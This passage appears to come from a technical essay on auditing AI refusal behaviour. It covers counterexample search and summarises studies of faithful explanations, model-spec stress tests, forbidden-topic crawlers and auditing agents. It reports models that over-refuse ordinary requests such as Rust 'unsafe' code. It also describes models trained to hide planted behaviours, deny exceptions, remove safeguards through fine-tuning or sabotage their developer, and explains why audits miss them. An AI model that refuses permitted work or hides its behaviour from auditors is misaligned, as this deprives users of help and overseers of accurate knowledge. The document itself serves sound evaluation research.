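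Explanations of individual decisions look more promising. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain it. Five other models then predicted the decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. Explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, and a model's own explanation helped slightly more than one written by a different model that had made the same decision. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five models. The benefit was smallest on moral dilemmas, at 6%, which is a concern because refusals often involve moral judgements.

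These findings are compatible because an explanation of one decision only has to carry over to similar cases, while a prediction of a general rate has to summarise behaviour across many different cases.

Training can improve a model's self-description. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer" that shares a model's parameters and learns to answer questions about what the model did or will do. Across five tests for problems such as sycophancy and reward hacking (cheating on a task to score well), the observer scored a bad case higher than a good one 90.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% when the assistant was asked directly. Two larger, separate models trained on the same data reached 68.4% and 64.7%, which suggests that access to the model's internals helped. The tests did not cover refusals. An outside auditor also cannot do this training, and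 would have to trust the developer to train the observer to be accurate.

### Using a stated policy in an audit

The best reason to ask a model for its policy is that the answer gives the auditor a rule to test. In the running example, finding an unknown feature list takes eight probes. If the model correctly describes its list as features 1, 2 and 3, the auditor can confirm it with four. If the description is wrong, the auditor loses only the probes spent testing it. A description can also suggest features to add to the candidate class, such as whether a request is fictional.

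Asking a model to describe its boundary reduces the number of probes most when its description includes an exception, because the auditor can then check that exception with one probe instead of searching for it. A description that rules out exceptions is much less useful, because the auditor still has to probe every combination to prove it.

A model's denial that it makes exceptions could still be weak evidence if models with exceptions were less likely to deny them. But Mittal's audit gives little reason to rely on this, since the stated policy of DeepSeek and Llama was absolute refusal for most categories, including many in which they often answered. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that the errors will tend to favour the model. A developer who wanted to hide an exception could also train the model to deny it.

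A contradiction between a model's stated limits and its behaviour is worth reporting in its own right, because users may rely on the stated limits. To find contradictions, an auditor has to look beyond the model's own examples and search for requests where its behaviour departs from the stated rule.

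## Automated search for counterexamples

An auditor can test a proposed rule by searching for a counterexample, which is a request the model handles differently than the rule predicts. The rule can come from a company's policy, the model's own description or a guess. If the auditor finds a counterexample, they change the rule to account for it and search again. Suppose the auditor in the running example starts with the policy of refusing a request when features 1, 2 and 3 are all present. The model refuses the question about fumigating a silo with phosphine, which should be answered under the policy, so the auditor drops feature 3 from the rule and looks for a counterexample to the new version. Automated auditors repeat the same steps, using a language model to write the requests.

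### Equivalence queries

Learning theory has an idealised version of this loop in which the search never fails. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes the equivalence query, in which the learner proposes a rule $h$ and receives either "yes" or a counterexample, which is any $x$ on which $h$ differs from the true rule. The learner cannot choose the counterexample, so a successful method has to work with any of them.

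One such method proposes the majority rule of the version space, as in the search behind Hegedüs's upper bound. Each counterexample eliminates at least half of the candidates, so eight counterexamples are enough for the 256 feature lists. At the start, the majority rule is to refuse only when all eight features are present. If the model refuses a request that lacks some of these features, that request is a counterexample, and the auditor crosses the missing features off the list.

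One equivalence query can replace hundreds of probes. If a model departs from the policy on exactly one of the 256 combinations, finding the exception takes up to 255 probes. With an equivalence query, the auditor proposes the policy itself and receives the exception, because it is the only possible counterexample. But with a language model, the auditor also has to answer the query, and so still has to find the exception.

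### Helpful and unhelpful counterexamples

The number of rounds depends on which counterexample the search returns. Suppose the model follows the policy and the auditor first proposes the list of all eight features, which is five too many.

| Who picks the counterexample | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| Someone helpful | 1 |
| Chance, with all counterexamples equally likely | 2.8 on average |
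| Someone unhelpful | 5 |

A helpful person picks the plain poisoning request, which has only features 1, 2 and 3, so the auditor can cross off the five surplus features at once. An unhelpful person picks requests that each lack only one surplus feature. A random counterexample lacks about half of the surplus features that remain.

Kumar, Chen and Singla (2021) prove in *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm* that one well-chosen counterexample is enough for a feature list of any length, whereas the number needed with the worst choices is proportional to the number of features. For boxes in $d$ dimensions with $n$ steps on each scale, two well-chosen counterexamples are enough, while the worst case takes at least on the order of $d\log n$. They also state that random counterexamples to feature lists require a number at least proportional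 to the number of features. This bound can hold if every available request lacks exactly one feature, but not if all combinations are equally likely, as in the table, where the average grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

Much of the saving comes from the order in which the learner proposes rules. Kumar and colleagues show that if the learner may propose any rule that fits, the number of counterexamples needed in the best case equals the ordinary teaching dimension. The policy then needs four counterexamples, which the four-probe test supplies.

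An auditor has no helper to pick counterexamples, but can make one more useful by removing features that aren't needed for the refusal. Suppose the search finds a refused request with features 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8. The auditor removes each feature in turn and restores it only if the model answers without it. Six more probes reduce the request to features 1, 2 and 3, the same request a helper would have picked.

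Random counterexamples are often good enough. In *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, Angluin and Dohrn (2017) study learners that may propose only members of the candidate class. In the worst case, such a learner can need a number of queries proportional to the number of candidates $N$, but with random counterexamples it needs at most $\log_2 N$ in expectation.

The class of models with exactly one exception shows why. The auditor has to guess where the exception is, and a wrong guess differs from the model on two requests, the guessed exception and the real one. If an unhelpful opponent always returns the guessed exception as the counterexample, each round eliminates only one candidate, so the search can take 255 rounds. A counterexample chosen at random from the two requests reveals the real exception half the time.

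*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any method of choosing counterexamples that gives the same result when the proposed rule and the true rule are swapped, such as returning the simplest counterexample. The expected number of rounds is then at most proportional to the Littlestone dimension, which is the depth of the deepest tree of requests in which every possible sequence of refusals and answers fits some candidate. This dimension is 8 for the feature lists and 1 for the models with exactly one exception.

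Many automated searchers don't meet this condition. For example, a searcher that looks only for harmful answers would never report an unexpected refusal, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### When the search can fail

Angluin's practical substitute for an equivalence query is a batch of random requests. If the model's behaviour differs from the proposed rule on any of them, the auditor has a counterexample. If not, the auditor accepts the rule. To be $1-\delta$ confident that the accepted rule is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of requests, the batch for the $i$-th proposal needs

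$$q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

requests. The batches grow because every new proposal is another chance to accept a bad rule. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the first batch has 369 requests and the ninth has 924. The majority method for the feature lists could need all nine, or about 5,800 probes in total, when eight well-chosen probes identify the list. The random batches have one advantage, which is that the final check still holds if the model's rule isn't a feature list at all.

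A directed search usually finds rare counterexamples faster than random requests. A single counterexample disproves the claim being tested, as long as its label is right and the model's answer is stable. But if a directed search finds nothing, the $3/n$ bound doesn't apply, because the probes aren't a random sample of the traffic. The auditor has learned only that this searcher found no counterexample within its budget. That result is more reassuring if the same searcher often finds faults in models known to have them.

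### Choosing where to look

An auditor who can send only a limited number of probes should avoid those whose answers are easy to predict. If the auditor has a list of candidate boundaries, they can do this by sending the request that splits the candidates most evenly.

Nobody has such a list of candidates for a language model, but other models can stand in for them. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a system that ran several models on the same software tasks. One incorrect code translation passed the system's checks, and nobody noticed the error until a second model, which the team was trying out to save money, produced a different result. Disagreement between models is a good reason to look more closely. Because models share training data, they also share many mistakes, so their agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

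Another approach is to fit a cheap statistical model, called a surrogate, that predicts how the target will do on requests nobody has sent yet. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, use a surrogate that gives each request a predicted failure score $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, based partly on how earlier models did. The searcher considers only requests with

$$\mu + \beta\sigma \ge \lambda,$$

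where $\lambda$ is the score that counts as a failure and $\beta$ sets how much benefit of the doubt a request gets. Among these, it picks the one with the greatest uncertainty. Take $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$. A request with a score of 0.90 ± 0.05 qualifies, and so does one with 0.45 ± 0.20, but one with 0.10 ± 0.30 does not. The searcher sends the second, because the first would almost certainly fail and teach it little.

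Such a searcher can still get stuck on one kind of failure. If it finds that the model miscounts apples, it may keep writing questions about apples. Huang and colleagues therefore add a separate step that picks a topic using a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which favours topics that have produced failures but keeps returning to those it has rarely tried. A language model then adapts known failures to the chosen topic.

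They gave each search 100 tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash and repeated the experiment ten times. Their methods found failures at about two to five times the rate of other methods that generate tests with a language model, and the failures were more varied. The tests were mathematics and general reasoning questions, so it isn't clear that the methods would show the same gain on refusals.

Surrogates can also make estimates of an overall failure rate more precise. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), using a small model to choose which examples to label reduced error by a median of 32% compared with choosing at random, with up to 400 labels. But the surrogate needs to resemble the target. Huang and colleagues found that basing one on badly matched earlier models could make the error up to 100 times larger.

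### Stress-testing a written policy

The largest search based on disagreement looked for faults in the written policies. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They sampled 150,000 pairs of values and had language models write requests in which serving one value meant giving up some of the other. They also added versions in which the user clearly favours one side, bringing the total to more than 410,000 requests. They sent these to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and collected nearly five million responses.

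For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and placed every response on both scales. The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations of the models' positions. A score of 1.5 or higher counts as high disagreement and means that at least two models are three or more points apart on that value.

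Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three models as judges, one of which (o3) was also among the five tested. A majority of the judges flagged all five responses as violations or unclear cases for 9.7% of the requests on which the five models disagreed strongly, and for 0.7% of those on which they disagreed little.

If the specification were clear, at least one of five very different responses should usually comply. Zhang and colleagues therefore take cases where none does as signs that the specification is contradictory or vague. For example, it tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to withhold dangerous information. If a request could serve either research or harm, refusing it breaks the first principle and answering it breaks the second. An auditor who finds such a request has a counterexample to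 the policy and can't fairly count either response against the model.

The size of the problem depends heavily on the judges. Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of responses. If one judge's objection is enough to flag a response, the share of high-disagreement requests on which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. Some of the judges' disputes, such as whether a science curriculum that leaves out evolution is factually accurate, also came from the specification.

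The search also found over-refusals. Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology, a refusal that Zhang and colleagues attribute to a separate safety filter. Several larger models refused to write code using Rust's "unsafe" feature, a standard part of that programming language, while smaller versions did not refuse.

But searching for disagreement misses the mistakes that all the models share. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues say this violates the specification, under which models should present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Seriously dangerous requests are also underrepresented, because the models used to write the requests often refused to write those.

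### Listing refused topics

Another kind of search tries to list every topic a model refuses to discuss. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested an automated crawler on Tulu-3-8B. The model's developers published the data they used to train its refusals, so the crawler's results could be checked against the 36 topics in that data. The crawler used each refused topic it found to look for others, and was limited to 1,000 prompts.

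According to the abstract, the crawler found 31 of the 36 topics, but the results by category add up to 30. Simply asking the model what it refuses found 28 with fewer prompts, so the crawler added little on this model. But on DeepSeek-R1-70B, asking did not reveal the politically censored topics that the crawler found. The crawler also found refusals on such topics in a compressed version of Perplexity's R1-1776, a variant of the DeepSeek model that Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship and checked with a fixed set of questions.

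Most topics the crawler missed concern the form of a request, such as a user sharing a dream or asking for a recommendation. An early version made this worse by inserting each topic into a fixed question, like "What do you think of fraud?". This question works for fraud but can't reveal that a model refuses incomplete requests. Rager and colleagues got better results by generating six realistic requests for each topic and counting the topic as refused if the model declined at least half.

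With only six requests, that threshold is rough. If a model refuses 30% of requests on a topic, the topic still has about a one in four chance of making the list. Even a correct list shows only which topics the model often refuses, so an auditor would need more probes, such as minimal pairs, to find which requests within a topic the model answers.

### How often auditors find planted behaviours

Researchers measure how strongly a failed search suggests that a model has no faults by building models with known faults and letting an automated auditor look for them. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel had found seven of ten planted behaviours.

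Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B using each of four training methods, which produced 56 models. The behaviours include withholding information from users who might harm animals and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

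The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens per investigation and then make ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Over 16 runs per model, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs by conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best of the extra tools, which had another model write many varied prompts at once.

If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five runs would find a planted behaviour 89% of the time. But the chances differ greatly between behaviours. The agent, using only conversation, detected the withholding of information about animals in 60 of 64 runs. It detected a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs on one pair of training methods, while several of the extra tools raised that to 14 or 15. Repeating a search that rarely detects a behaviour achieves little, so an auditor with budget left over may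 do better to change the method.

More information didn't always help either. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries of conversations from another automated auditor, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. It recognised undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but recognised the behaviour about animals in only 37. With the summaries, the agent sent about a third as many probes of its own as it did without them.

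The way a model acquired its behaviour affected success as much as the choice of tools did. Average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which combination a naturally occurring fault would resemble. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so these rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

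Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured false alarms. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data, which customers can use to remove its safeguards. The auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4, gave each fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited eight harmful models and five benign ones, 20 times each. The table shows the share of harmful models it caught when the researchers set the score threshold to allow a given rate of false alarms.

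| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The customer's training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Requests and training data | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Requests and training data, ten audits pooled | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| All tools, single audit | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

An auditor who could only send requests did barely better than one who flagged models at random. Many of the harmful models behave well unless a request takes a particular form, and an auditor learns which form to try from the training data. In AuditBench, by contrast, some planted behaviours show up in ordinary conversation, which helps explain why an agent with only chat access could find them.

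The figures for a 1% false alarm rate depend on a single false alarm in 100 audits of benign models, and the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Allowing no false alarms cuts the detection rate with all tools from 56.2% to 6.2%. Pooling ten audits still catches about half of the harmful models, whether one false alarm is allowed or none.

Some of the false alarms also had a basis. A model fine-tuned on a language with little training data sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. Egler and colleagues count a high score for this model as an error because the customer meant no harm, but an auditor of refusals would want to know that the model sometimes failed to refuse.

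If only one customized model in 100 were harmful, most flags would be false even with a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, as with the sandbagging test. About one in 220 of the models the auditor cleared would be harmful.

People working with automated auditors may do better, but the evidence is limited. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person using an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign models. With so few models, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% and the false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The sabotaging models also hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing.
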